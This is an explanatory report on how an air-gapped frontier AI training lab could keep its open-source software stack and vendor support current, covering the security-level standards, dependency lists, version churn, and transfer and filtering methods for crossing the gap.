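# Air-gapped AI research: keeping an isolated training cluster supplied with open-source software and vendor support

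## What an air-gapped AI lab is and what it would be cut off from

An air-gapped AI lab develops artificial intelligence models on a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system. The term "air gap" comes from computer security. Data still crosses the gap, but only by controlled transfer, such as when someone checks the contents of a disk and then carries it in. Security researchers have proposed such labs mostly as a defence against spies who would steal or sabotage the most capable models. But AI training depends heavily on outside software and technical support. It runs on open-source software (code that anyone may read, copy and change), which its maintainers revise week by week. It also needs chips whose manufacturers keep part of the accompanying code secret, and help from those manufacturers' engineers when something breaks.

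Such a lab would guard its model weights more closely than anything else. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to any input. For a leading model, they fill terabytes of storage. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), explains why a thief would want them. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million on training GPT-4, its leading model at the time. Anyone who had the weights of such a model could use it to produce about 750 words of text for less than half a cent, without restrictions or monitoring.

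Training runs on accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of AI very fast. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes the software that makes thousands of them work together. Firmware, the code built into the hardware, starts and controls each component. Drivers and toolkits, such as CUDA for Nvidia chips and ROCm for AMD chips, let programs use the accelerators. Researchers build models with frameworks such as PyTorch, and libraries such as Megatron Core and DeepSpeed spread the work over many machines. A scheduler, often Slurm or Kubernetes, decides which job runs where, and the lab's own code sits on top. Together these layers form the training stack. The upper layers are largely open source, but the firmware and much of the Nvidia software just above it are not.

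A classified network is a government network approved for secret information. People who work on one call it the high side and the ordinary unclassified network the low side. Most knowledge of how to run modern software in isolation comes from classified networks, but a private company with no government secrets could also have an air-gapped lab.

### The case for isolation

RAND interviewed more than 30 specialists in security and AI, listed 38 ways to get at model weights, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. It also defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each class. A lab at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and a lab at SL2 can probably stop opportunistic attempts by professionals. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. SL4 should stop the routine operations of leading state agencies, and SL5 should stop most of the few top-priority operations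 of the most capable states.

Isolation becomes unavoidable only at the top of this scale. RAND judged that nobody could use off-the-shelf products and standard practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its SL5 benchmark therefore calls for all weights not in production use to be kept on a completely isolated network. It also restricts where software may come from, for example to code the lab writes itself or code from "an extremely reliable source". Read literally, this rule would exclude much of the stack described above, which volunteers and rival companies write together.

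RAND concluded in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed widely about what SL5 requires. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They disagreed most about measures that make researchers less productive, as an air gap plainly would. In *Security*, a talk to an AI safety audience, Thiergart (2025) informally estimated that most leading labs were around the boundary between SL2 and SL3, though they may have moved since.

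Thiergart directs the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together security staff from AI labs, data-centre operators and former government officials. The group published its first draft standard, version 0.1, in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the adversary as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, spending years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. The standard is chiefly meant for a lab close to automating AI research, because a model that can do that work is worth more to a rival state than one that answers customers' questions.

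The standard also covers more than RAND did. RAND considered only the theft of weights, while the standard adds research methods, software and the integrity of the models, which a saboteur might damage without stealing anything. Because weights are large, the standard protects them by capping, in hardware, how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. If the cap were one megabit per second (the standard leaves the real figure open), copying out two terabytes of weights would take 185 days, but a ten-kilobyte file describing a new training method would take less than a tenth of a second. The cap therefore doesn't protect ideas, and if those matter, the researchers have to work inside the air gap as well.

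Model development, training and internal use take place on an outer SL5 Network, which is air-gapped from everything else. This network may link several sites, including city offices, over encrypted lines, provided every site meets the same physical standards. Within it, any system that directly accesses the model weights must be in a weight enclave, a further isolated area confined to a single facility. Enclaves run only tested and cryptographically signed code, while the outer network allows more experimentation. The company's own security chief accredits the site, whereas a government official would accredit a classified site.

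The goal is for labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, not to work this way today. (The SL5 Task Force's web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives three to six months.) Thiergart and colleagues therefore began with the things that take years to arrange, such as shielded buildings, vetted staff and chips with security features that designers must include before manufacture. The draft covers hardware supply at length but open-source software only briefly. Incoming code must pass through a screening area. For critical components that a lab cannot trust, the standard recommends custom development, with the source code, build scripts and tests kept so that maintenance can continue. None of the open questions at the end of the draft concerns how a lab would keep its outside software up to date.

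That ordering is reasonable if software can wait, but it may not be able to. A lab that takes up the option will have worked with a constant internet connection until then, and it would have six months to replace every habit and tool that depends on one. The Task Force has a working group on software security, so later versions may cover software in more detail.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the first-named author of the RAND study, addresses the problem more directly. Nevo wants the US government to spend two to three years developing the means to reach SL5, in hardware, software, personnel, facilities and shared security operations. He argues for public money because companies bear only part of the harm when a foreign state compromises their systems, and a company that alone pays for strong security falls behind its competitors. On software, he asks the National Security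 Agency and others to audit what AI companies already run, including the dependencies between components, and asks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for tools that replace insecure dependencies with verified ones. These measures would make existing code safer, but would not by themselves keep an isolated lab supplied with new releases.

Official guidance is even less developed. In a July 2026 draft, Guo and Tomlinson report that AI data centres have no established security standards of their own. They say data centres must sometimes adopt physical air-gapping to keep training data untainted and lawful, and they mention rate-limited gateways as an extra for high-security sites. They count the software supply chain among the main threats but recommend no procedure for bringing software into an isolated site.

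### Running, fine-tuning and training

News reports about AI on secret networks mostly describe running or fine-tuning a finished model, though they can give the impression that air-gapped AI development already exists. Running a model, which engineers call inference, means copying in the weights and a program that serves them. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a comparatively small body of new data. Training a frontier model is harder because it means producing the weights from scratch on tens of thousands of accelerators over weeks or months, while researchers keep changing the code.

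Running finished models on classified networks is now routine. On 1 May 2026 the US Department of Defense signed agreements with seven companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks (Martin 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). By September the department was about to finish moving its classified work off Anthropic's models (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Isolation of this kind is meant to protect the customer's data, whereas an SL5 lab would isolate its network to protect the model. The MIT Lincoln Laboratory report *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos 2026) recommends air-gapped AI because users of cloud services expose their own secrets to the supplier, as Samsung's staff did when they leaked source code through ChatGPT.

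Fine-tuning on air-gapped systems seems to be getting under way. In March 2026 The Decoder described a Pentagon plan to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train their models on classified data in accredited data centres. Until then the models could process such data but not be trained on it. The department planned to test the idea on unclassified data first. In June the software company Palantir announced a product for air-gapped sites. It uses Nemotron, a family of models whose weights Nvidia publishes. Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments* says government agencies can train these models on their own data and keep the resulting weights, but it gives no example of an agency that has done so. Vincent's report mentions early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models, though these could have been tuned on an ordinary network and then moved to an isolated one.

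No lab or agency has publicly reported training a leading model from scratch behind an air gap. Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. Nevo proposes pilot sites that would support inference "but not pretraining", the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

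The record of 2026 is only partly reassuring. An agency that runs a finished model can freeze the software around it for months and replace the model if it disappoints. A lab training at the frontier has much less freedom to freeze its software, because its researchers want new methods soon after they appear and new chips need new drivers.

### What the gap severs

Researchers would first notice the loss of package indexes. When someone installs a Python library on a connected cluster, the installer finds it in a public index, usually PyPI, and downloads it with the libraries it needs and any libraries those need in turn. On an air-gapped cluster, the installation fails at the first lookup unless the lab keeps its own copy of the index. The lab would also lose access to code-hosting sites such as GitHub. It can copy the source code, but an ordinary copy doesn't include the bug reports and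 discussions where an engineer might learn that someone else has had the same crash.

An air-gapped lab would also lose access to its chip makers' online services. Vendors distribute drivers, firmware and security notices through customer portals. They also diagnose faults remotely, using logs and error counts sent by the customer or a live session on the failing machine. Guo and Tomlinson describe large AI data centres as places where hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, so the isolated lab would often need this help. Under RAND's SL5 benchmark, staff could not work around the loss by connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

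Some internet connections are easy to overlook because no person uses them. Some commercial programs must contact a licence server before they will run. Some security features rely on attestation, in which a chip supplies cryptographic proof of the firmware it is running, and that proof may be checked by the manufacturer's online service. A lab might not discover such a dependency until it disconnects the cluster and something fails to start.

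An air-gapped lab would also lose direct access to public documentation, forums, newly published papers and outside AI assistants. Losing the assistants would matter less to a frontier lab than to most organisations, because it has capable models of its own. Thiergart and colleagues expect models inside the SL5 Network to write and run research experiments. However, those models would have no information about a library released last week unless someone had brought in the documentation.

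The effect of isolation depends on the size of the site and how often it takes deliveries. The example cluster, an imaginary site with illustrative figures, has 32,768 accelerators, 300 researchers and one software transfer a week. At eight accelerators to a server, a common arrangement, it has 4,096 servers. If a software bug halts the whole cluster at a random moment and a fix already exists outside, the average wait for the next transfer is three and a half days (84 hours), which wastes about 2.75 million accelerator-hours. A real lab would seldom lose so much, since its staff could go back to an older version, give the machines other jobs or arrange an emergency delivery. However, the estimate leaves out the time needed to check that the fix is safe to bring in, which would lengthen the wait.

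## Listing what a training run depends on and how fast it changes

An air-gapped lab receives only the software someone requests, so its engineers need a complete list of what a training run uses before they disconnect the cluster. They also need to know which versions work together. Each layer of the training stack limits which versions can run above it, and the upper layers change every few weeks.

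### From firmware to framework

The next layer above the firmware and the driver is CUDA on Nvidia hardware or ROCm on AMD's. Each includes a compiler that turns source code into kernels, small programs in the machine instructions of a particular generation of accelerator, and a runtime that launches them.

Chip makers supply ready-made kernels for common operations. Nvidia's cuBLAS library multiplies matrices, and its cuDNN library covers operations specific to neural networks. NCCL moves data between accelerators, for example to combine the weight changes that thousands of them compute from different batches of text. AMD's equivalent is RCCL. When no library has a fast kernel for an operation, engineers can write one in Triton, a language based on Python with its own compiler. XLA, a compiler first developed at Google, optimises a whole model's arithmetic together.

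Researchers mostly see the framework. PyTorch records each operation as the model runs, then works backwards through the record to find how each weight should change. JAX, Google's framework, relies on the XLA compiler. A training run also needs Megatron Core or DeepSpeed, a scheduler, and data tools. The data tools cut text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that models read, and deliver them fast enough to keep the accelerators busy.

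Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang also belong on the list, although they are mainly used to run finished models. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights. The inference engine generates the attempts, so it needs updated weights repeatedly during the run. The release notes for vLLM's *v0.29.0* describe a new way to transfer them, in which each worker fetches only its own share. A lab that uses reinforcement learning has to keep two large programs, the trainer and the inference engine, compatible with each other.

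### Release intervals

PyTorch and vLLM show how quickly the upper layers change. The table counts feature releases, which add functions, separately from the smaller releases that mostly fix bugs.

| Software | Releases counted | Period | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, feature releases | 5 (2.10 to 2.14) | 21 January to 2 September 2026 | 56 days |
| vLLM, feature releases | 10 (0.12 to 0.21) | 3 December 2025 to 15 May 2026 | 18 days |
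| vLLM, all releases | 17 | 3 December 2025 to 15 May 2026 | 10 days |

PyTorch is releasing new versions more often. By its own count, it made four major releases in 2025. In January, the *2.10 Release Blog* (PyTorch, 2026) announced a move from quarterly releases to one every two months, and by early December PyTorch had reached version 2.15, its sixth feature release in twelve months. vLLM also kept up its pace after May. Over the whole year, its version number rose from 0.12 to 0.33, or one step about every two and a half weeks.

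Each release is large. PyTorch 2.14 contained 2,995 commits (recorded changes to the code) from 487 contributors, according to PyTorch, or about 53 a day since the previous version. vLLM 0.33.0 contained 927 commits from 389 contributors, according to the project's home page, *The High-Throughput and Memory-Efficient inference and serving engine for LLMs*. No lab could review all of this by hand, and few would need most of it. PyTorch 2.14, for instance, includes a lot of new code for Apple computers.

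Some of the changes matter a lot to a large cluster, though. When one machine fails during a big job, the usual remedy is to stop the whole group of processes and start again. PyTorch 2.14 added a way to rebuild the group in place, so a job can recover without restarting. The developers label the feature unstable, meaning they may still change how programs call it. A lab that had frozen its software in August would have to do without the feature or copy it into an older version by hand.

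Old versions get little support. vLLM (2026) lists every release since June 2023, and up to May 2026 the maintainers never issued a fix for an older feature version once the next one was out. Between December and May, each version could receive fixes for only 9 to 32 days. A lab that wants a later fix must upgrade to the new version or apply the fix to its own copy, which has drawbacks of its own.

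The new version may also behave differently. The *v0.29.0* notes list a fix for silent corruption when a model runs in stages across several machines, and any lab running models this way would want that fix. The same release removed support for ten model designs, changed the default method for combining results across accelerators, and made a rewritten core component standard for all models.

### What one installation brings in

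Installing vLLM also installs many other packages. Version 0.21.0, from May 2026, lists 69 packages as direct dependencies. The list allows any version of 22 of them and a range of versions for another 31. The remaining 16, including PyTorch, are pinned, meaning that vLLM requires one exact version of each.

Some of the version ranges exclude releases in the middle. vLLM 0.21.0 accepts version 4.56 or later of Transformers, a library of model designs, but rejects versions 5.0 through 5.5.0. It also requires client libraries published by OpenAI and Anthropic, because it offers the same programming interfaces as those companies' services. An isolated lab would have to import and check both libraries, even though its cluster could never connect to either company's services.

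The packages on this list have their own dependencies, which are transitive dependencies of vLLM. PyTorch pins an exact version of Triton, so PyTorch 2.7.1, for example, installs Triton 3.3.1, according to *Torch downstream build does not depend on Triton*, a bug report from Red Hat, which sells supported builds of open-source software. Red Hat also recorded that PyTorch 2.7.0 pins cuDNN, cuBLAS and at least four other Nvidia libraries. Choosing a version of vLLM therefore also fixes the version of PyTorch and, through it, the versions of Triton and cuBLAS.

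Nvidia's *Package Index* gives an idea of the total. It lists the contents of a container (a program bundled with the software it needs) for running models. Alphabetically from "rich" to "zipp", it has 43 Python packages, while vLLM 0.21.0 has 16 direct dependencies in that range. If that ratio held for the whole alphabet, vLLM's 69 direct dependencies would mean about 185 packages in total. This estimate is rough because the container may include tools that vLLM doesn't need. It also leaves out the operating system's packages, which the index lists separately.

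Roughly half of the 69 direct dependencies include compiled code, which is hard to inspect and runs only on the kind of machine it was built for. PyTorch 2.15.0 comes as 28 compiled files totaling 9.0 GB, one for each combination of seven Python variants and four platforms. A cluster with one kind of server and one Python version needs only one of these files, which is 539 MB. The matching file for vLLM 0.33.0 is 336 MB. The Nvidia libraries are separate downloads and probably add more than two gigabytes. The whole installation would fit on a cheap memory stick, so its size wouldn't prevent a weekly transfer.

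The harder problem is getting the right files. In *vLLM and PyTorch Work Together to Improve the Developer Experience on aarch64*, Kaichao You, who represents vLLM on the PyTorch Foundation's technical committee, describes a failure that took about 18 months to fix. At a hackathon in October 2024, You tried to install vLLM on a server with an Nvidia GPU and an ARM processor. The installer reported success, but PyTorch couldn't find the GPU.

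For ARM machines, PyPI had only a CPU-only version of PyTorch. The GPU version was on PyTorch's own server. An engineer could install it from there, but if any package in vLLM's dependency tree required a different PyTorch version, the installer replaced it with the CPU-only version from PyPI and gave no error message. vLLM's developers worked around this with a script that deleted every mention of PyTorch from their own list of requirements. The GPU version was added to PyPI with PyTorch 2.11 in spring 2026.

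That fault is gone, but a copy of PyPI would still be incomplete. PyTorch published the Python 3.15 files for version 2.14 only on its own server, and vLLM keeps its AMD builds on a server of its own. vLLM's installation instructions now include a second command that downloads precompiled kernels after the packages are installed. An engineer who copied only the packages would miss the kernels.

A lab that compiles PyTorch itself needs additional tools. The first build takes only 30 to 60 minutes, but its requirements are easy to underestimate. Red Hat's staff, who build PyTorch professionally, opened a task called *Torch dependencies missing from the index* after finding that they needed more packages than they had listed. The requirements also become stricter over time. PyTorch 2.10 needed a C++17 compiler, while 2.15 needs one that fully supports C++20.

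The practical starting point is a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package the installer chose, direct or transitive. Engineers would generate it for the isolated cluster's Python version, processor and accelerator. They could then install from local copies on a test machine disconnected from the network, start a small training job and see what is missing. This test would catch the kernel download, which appears in no list of packages. They would have to repeat the test at each upgrade, because the dependencies change. Version 0.29.0 of vLLM, for example, added the package InstantTensor for a feature that is off by default.

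### Why new chips force new software

vLLM pins PyTorch because it contains kernels compiled against one particular version. In *Hard prereq on Torch 2.9.0*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user had PyTorch 2.9.1 and found that vLLM would install only with 2.9.0. The user asked whether it was safe to override the requirement. The answer was no, because the kernels are too closely tied to the PyTorch version.

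Mismatches lower in the stack also cause problems. vLLM's developers once built it with CUDA 12.9 while PyTorch's standard version used 12.8. Installing the two together brought in the older cuBLAS, which conflicted with vLLM at runtime, so the developers went back to CUDA 12.8 (vLLM's *[Build] Downgrade default CUDA version to 12.8 for PyTorch cu128 compatibility*).

Developers use a compatibility matrix to record which versions work together. The next table combines PyTorch's *Release Compatibility Matrix* with later PyTorch announcements. Volta, Blackwell and Rubin are generations of Nvidia accelerators that first shipped in 2017, 2024 and 2026.

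| PyTorch version | CUDA versions with a ready-made build | What changed for hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | 12.6, 12.8, 13.0 (experimental) | The 12.8 build supports both Volta and Blackwell |
| 2.11 | 12.6, 12.8, 13.0 (default) | The 12.8 build drops Volta |
| 2.12 | 12.6, 13.0, 13.2 (experimental) | PyTorch withdraws the 12.8 build |
| 2.14 | 12.6, 13.0, 13.2 | PyTorch's compiler can target Rubin |

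Buying new hardware can force a lab to replace nearly every layer of its software stack. If a lab wants to add Blackwell machines to a cluster that it froze on CUDA 12.6, it needs a new driver because the old one doesn't recognise the chips. Blackwell also requires CUDA 12.8 or later, according to vLLM's documentation, because earlier compilers can't produce kernels for it. The lab then needs a PyTorch build that uses the newer CUDA, the Triton version pinned by that build, and a vLLM compiled against the same PyTorch build.

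New software can also end support for old chips. PyTorch's developers wanted a newer cuDNN for version 2.11, but it doesn't work on Volta, according to PyTorch's notes. Volta owners had to use the CUDA 12.6 build, which doesn't support Blackwell. So no ready-made build of PyTorch 2.11 supports both generations, although one build of 2.10 did. A frontier lab is unlikely to train on Volta today, but the chips it buys now will eventually lose support too.

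CUDA versions don't stay available for long either. PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)* announced the end of the 12.8 build on the grounds that maintaining it took work and no longer gave users a clear benefit. vLLM generally follows PyTorch's choices. According to its notes, it made CUDA 13.0 the default in version 0.20.0, in April 2026. The same release moved to PyTorch 2.11, which the developers describe as a breaking change for users' environments. vLLM dropped CUDA 12.9 in version 0.33.0, at most about seven months later.

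A lab could avoid some of this by running two software stacks. Nvidia's newer drivers can generally run programs built with older CUDA versions, so the old machines could keep their software while the new ones got a current set. Developers can also include an intermediate form of their kernels, called PTX, which a new driver can translate for a chip released after the program was compiled, but the translated code usually lacks the optimisations that make the new chip worth buying. With two stacks, the lab would also have to test every change twice, and spreading one training run over all its machines would be harder.

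Going without new chips would set a lab back. In November 2026 the vLLM (2026) blog reported that a rack of Rubin accelerators produced 58 times the output of a comparable Blackwell rack on one model at one high response speed. That figure was chosen for a headline and applies to running a model, and training gains are likely to be much smaller. But rivals with the new chips would still gain an advantage that a lab with frozen software couldn't match.

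Early buyers may find that the public software isn't ready for their machines. The first optional vLLM builds for Rubin, in version 0.29.0, use CUDA 13.4 and 13.5. The final test release of PyTorch 2.14 had ready-made builds only up to CUDA 13.2, so a lab that wanted the newer CUDA would have had to compile PyTorch itself.

Even on a connected network, the newest versions of all the packages rarely work together. vLLM 0.33.0 uses PyTorch 2.14, although 2.15 is out. When a new PyTorch appears, vLLM's developers must also update other packages that depend on it, such as FlashInfer, a library of fast kernels. vLLM's documentation advises them to compile these packages from source, because waiting for each project to publish a release would take too long. Some companies sell a tested combination to spare customers this work. Databricks, which runs a data and AI platform, moved its customers to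 CUDA 13, PyTorch 2.11, vLLM 0.24.0 and Transformers 5.8.1 in a single upgrade. An isolated lab would probably do best to import tested sets in the same way.

Some version constraints are loosening. TorchVision, PyTorch's companion library for images, used to need a new version with every PyTorch release. Version 0.29 will work with PyTorch 2.14 and later. If vLLM and the kernel libraries also worked across PyTorch releases, a lab could upgrade one layer at a time, but their kernels depend much more heavily on PyTorch's internals.

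### What labs disclose about their own software

Frontier labs publish little about their training stacks beyond the names of the main frameworks. Google trained Gemini 2.5 with JAX and Pathways, its own system for coordinating many accelerators. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with HAI-LLM, a framework its engineers wrote. Neither company has said what share of its code comes unchanged from public open-source projects, or whether it froze its software versions during the run.

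Public projects give some indirect evidence that some AI labs use upstream software for at least part of their work, and that some of them help to write it. The credits for PyTorch 2.14 list engineers at Meta and at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI developer, alongside staff from Nvidia, Intel and Apple. Meta's engineers wrote much of the new code for recovering from machine failures. Labs that release their weights also tend to support vLLM from the day of release, as Mistral did with Mistral Large 4.

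Altered copies also appear to be common. vLLM's developers kept their workarounds after PyTorch 2.11 solved the ARM problem because, Kaichao You explains, advanced users still need to install vLLM without disturbing a PyTorch they have patched or compiled themselves. One advantage for an isolated lab that relies on such a copy is that its staff already know how to build the software without waiting for an official release.

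One reason to keep software versions fixed during a run is that a new kernel may add the same numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the rounding errors. In reinforcement learning, this can make the inference engine and the trainer calculate different probabilities for the same model answer, which distorts the training. PyTorch reports that exact repeatability from run to run has been among the features most requested by users who train at scale. Version 2.10 added a tool that computes a fingerprint of every intermediate result, so engineers can find the operation where two runs begin to differ.

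A complete freeze is risky too, because a run that lasts months may hit a bug that only a newer version fixes. Labs probably keep most versions fixed and apply selected fixes when a job restarts. If so, an isolated lab could schedule larger upgrades between runs and reserve urgent transfers for faults that stop or corrupt a run. Its researchers would still want newer software for experiments during a run, so the cluster would need to hold several versions of the software stack at once.

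## Moving software onto an isolated network

On an air-gapped cluster, every package, container and model arrives as a file that someone chose, copied and checked. The lab keeps these files on an internal mirror, a server that answers installation requests in the same format as a public index such as PyPI. Researchers can then use their normal installation commands for anything the lab has imported.

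### From request to installation

An import combines ordinary packaging work with the precautions that governments require on classified networks. The usual order is:

1. A researcher requests a package, container or model, naming the version and the reason for wanting it.
2. An engineer downloads it to a staging machine, an internet-connected computer outside the isolated network.
3. The engineer generates a lockfile for the cluster's platform and downloads every other package it lists.
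4. The engineer records a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and checks the publisher's digital signature if there is one.
5. Staff screen the files for malicious code, obtain any approval the site requires, and move the files across the gap.
6. A machine on the isolated side recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list.
7. An administrator loads the files into the internal mirror and keeps the older versions beside them.
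8. The administrator announces what has arrived.

A hash list that travels on the same drive as the files will reveal copying errors, but not tampering by someone who can rewrite both. The engineer should therefore sign the list with a key that stays off the drive. Even then, a matching hash shows only that the file is the one the engineer downloaded, so it won't reveal whether an attacker tampered with the release before that.

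The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) recommend logging who authorised each transfer, what was moved, where from and where to, when, why and how. Staff must check the whole log every month on Secret and Top Secret systems, and part of it on other systems. The aim is to notice unusual patterns, such as one person importing far more than their work needs.

An SL5 lab would have two boundaries for software to cross, one around the outer SL5 Network and one around the weight enclave inside it. Thiergart and colleagues require a staging area, physically separate from internal systems, where incoming data stays until it passes automated screening. People then review what the screening flags, or at least a sample of it, before a package enters the outer network. PyTorch handles the weights during training, so it would also need the testing and signing that the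 draft requires for code in a weight enclave. A plotting library could stay outside the enclave and would not need that testing and signing.

### Ways across the gap

The simplest method is to copy the files to a drive or disc and carry it in. Bachicha, who leads work on cross-domain transfers at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, lists this method, known as "sneakernet", alongside one-way links. Some sites require two people to take part, so that no employee can add an extra file alone. Hand-carried media hold a lot of data, need little special equipment and leave no permanent link for an attacker to exploit.

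Moving software by drive takes labour, and the drive can carry malware in and secrets out. In the US, DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent Authorization Form* (2020) requires staff to treat any media generated on a classified system as classified unless they complete a formal release procedure. A lab could apply the same principle by never taking an import drive back to the staging machine. Write-once discs make this rule easier to enforce, but a CD holds only about 700 MB, so one installation of vLLM and its dependencies would fill at least five.

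A data diode carries data in one direction only. An optical diode has a light source only on the sending side and a detector only on the receiving side, so no software fault or stolen password can make data flow backwards. However, ordinary network protocols depend on replies, because the sender repeats anything the receiver fails to confirm. The normal connection therefore ends at software on the sending side, which transmits the files as a one-way stream. Software on the receiving side then rebuilds them.

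The sending side of a data diode gets no confirmation that a file arrived, as the manufacturer OPSWAT points out in its manual *Cross-Domain Transfer (Data Diode)*. The sender can add redundant data or send everything twice, but only the hash check on the isolated side will show whether the copy is complete. A diode can run unattended and is faster than a courier, but it doesn't filter out harmful files.

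A diode also makes it debatable whether the network is still air-gapped. According to Shakudo, a company that sells AI infrastructure, NIST defines an air gap as a separation with no physical connection and no automated logical connection. A diode creates both, so a network with one doesn't meet that definition. The SL5 draft prohibits external network connections, so a lab's security chief would have to decide whether a one-way link counts as one.

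A cross-domain solution adds filters to the link and usually needs official approval. Transfer systems move files. Access systems, which Adam (2024) describes for the US Defense Department in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, only let someone at a high-side desk view and control a low-side computer. An access system would let researchers read public bug reports without importing them, but their keystrokes would leave the isolated network, and a search query can reveal a secret. In *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre asks organisations to design the whole data flow around the attackers they expect, and warns against thinking of cross-domain technology as one box between two networks.

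The Pentagon's IT agency, DISA, now uses a cross-domain solution from Amazon Web Services, instead of hand-carrying, to move some of its software onto classified networks. Mohseni (2025), in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*, reports that developers had often burned CDs to move data from unclassified to classified networks. Mohseni calls the new system faster but gives no transfer times or file limits, so it is hard to tell how well it would handle an AI lab's imports.

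### What "Raise the Bar" requires

The US National Security Agency (NSA) sets requirements, called Raise the Bar, for every cross-domain solution the US government operates. The NSA's cross-domain office revises them every year, and a device must be on the office's approved list before anyone can deploy it. The full text of the requirements is on a restricted government site, but Adam's slides outline them.

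The manufacturer Owl Cyber Defense explains in *Secure Data Sharing Over High Threat Networks* that traffic to or from a high-threat network, such as the internet, must cross a hardware-enforced one-way device. The company's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions* adds that developers must build each transfer and filtering function independently, so that one flaw doesn't defeat them all. It also says that no route may bypass the protections.

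These rules would not apply to a private lab with no government secrets. They cover systems that protect US classified information and systems for export, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. A lab might still choose an approved product because it has been tested. Adam estimates that building a new one takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars, and government laboratory testing alone takes months. A company hoping to switch to SL5 within six months would therefore have to buy an existing product or carry its software in by hand.

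### How filters treat software

Standard filtering techniques suit documents better than programs. Converting a Word file to PDF, for example, removes most hidden code while keeping the text. A compiled library can't be converted this way, because changing its contents would change its hash and could break the program. Software therefore needs a transfer route where filters inspect files without altering them.

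Official policies differ on whether to let programs through. GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025), part of New Zealand's government security manual, requires agencies to block all executables and active content from entering networks classified Confidential or above. Read literally, this rule would block PyTorch. The manual also advises agencies to create an exception process for blocked files that they have a valid reason to transfer, which an AI lab under such a rule would need every week.

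Australia allows executables if the gateway checks them first. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) requires the gateway to run them automatically in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and watch for suspicious behaviour. The gateway must also scan files with several antivirus engines, validate any signature or checksum, and block whatever it can't inspect. The sandbox is a weaker test for AI libraries than for ordinary programs, because a library does nothing until another program calls it, and code written for an accelerator won't run in a sandbox that has none.

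Archives need special handling because they can hide files from a scanner. Ready-to-install Python packages usually come as wheels, which are zip archives, and a container image is a stack of archives with thousands of files. Both countries' policies call for unpacking archives and inspecting their contents. They also allow limits on processing time, memory and disk space, because an attacker can build a small archive that expands until it overwhelms the filter. A filter with limits set for office documents might reject a legitimate 15 GB container, so the lab would need separate limits for software.

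Encryption causes a similar conflict. A lab will want to encrypt a drive while someone carries it, but the Australian rules require decryption before inspection. The screening station therefore needs the key, so staff have to protect that machine.

Conversion works for model weights, for example. Older weight files often use Python's pickle format, which can run code when opened. The newer safetensors format holds only arrays of numbers and a description of them. Converting pickle files to safetensors follows a British pattern for importing data, which Tutin, writing for the filter company Glasswall, summarises as turning complex formats into simple, verifiable ones. The conversion removes executable code from the file, but it can't remove harmful behaviour trained into the weights.

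### Copying the whole index or importing on request

A lab could copy all of PyPI so that researchers rarely have to ask for anything. According to PyPI Stats, a program called bandersnatch does this by downloading every package and version the lab's copy lacks. At the other extreme, the lab could import only what people request. The table assumes one transfer a week.

| | Whole index | On request |
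|---|---|---|
| Storage | 21.0 TB in 2024, probably more now | Gigabytes to a few terabytes |
| Packages exposed to researchers | 736,344 in March 2026 | Hundreds or thousands |
| Staleness | New releases arrive within a week | Versions stay old until someone asks |
| Wait for an unfamiliar package | None if it predates the last transfer | 3.5 days on average, plus checking |

A site with thousands of accelerators can afford the storage for a full PyPI mirror, but the index grows quickly. Stufft (2015), in *Current PyPI storage requirements?*, put it at about 215 GB. The 2024 total on PyPI's statistics page was nearly 100 times as large, which means the index doubled about every 15 or 16 months. If growth was steady, PyPI was adding roughly 200 GB a week by 2024, and a complete mirror would have to import and screen all of it.

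Much of this would be useless to the lab. The largest project in 2024 was a set of nightly test builds of TensorFlow, an older Google framework, at 426.5 GB. Compiled and other binary files make up nearly 75% of PyPI's uncompressed size, according to PyCoder's Weekly, and many are for machines or Python versions that a given cluster doesn't have. *You can now download PyPI locally* reports that nearly all the code on PyPI fits into less than 370 GB when stored in the version-control system Git. A lab could import that copy for engineers to search but not install from.

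A stronger objection to a complete mirror is that it exposes researchers to malicious packages. vLLM needs about 185 packages by the earlier estimate, or one in every 4,000 of those counted in piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026). Attackers sometimes publish malicious packages under names that resemble popular ones. If a researcher mistypes a name on a complete mirror, the installer may find the attacker's package. A selective mirror wouldn't contain that package, so the installation would fail.

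Importing software on request makes researchers wait. If the request list closes two days before each transfer to leave time for checks, the average wait rises from 3.5 days to 5.5. Researchers may stop asking and write their own substitutes, which the lab then has to maintain.

The best arrangement is probably a selective mirror that is updated automatically. The lab would list every package its researchers used over the past year and include new versions in each weekly transfer, limited to those for the cluster's platform. Researchers would need to request only packages not on the list. The mirror would also need separate stores for containers, models and operating-system packages, because a copy of PyPI doesn't include them.

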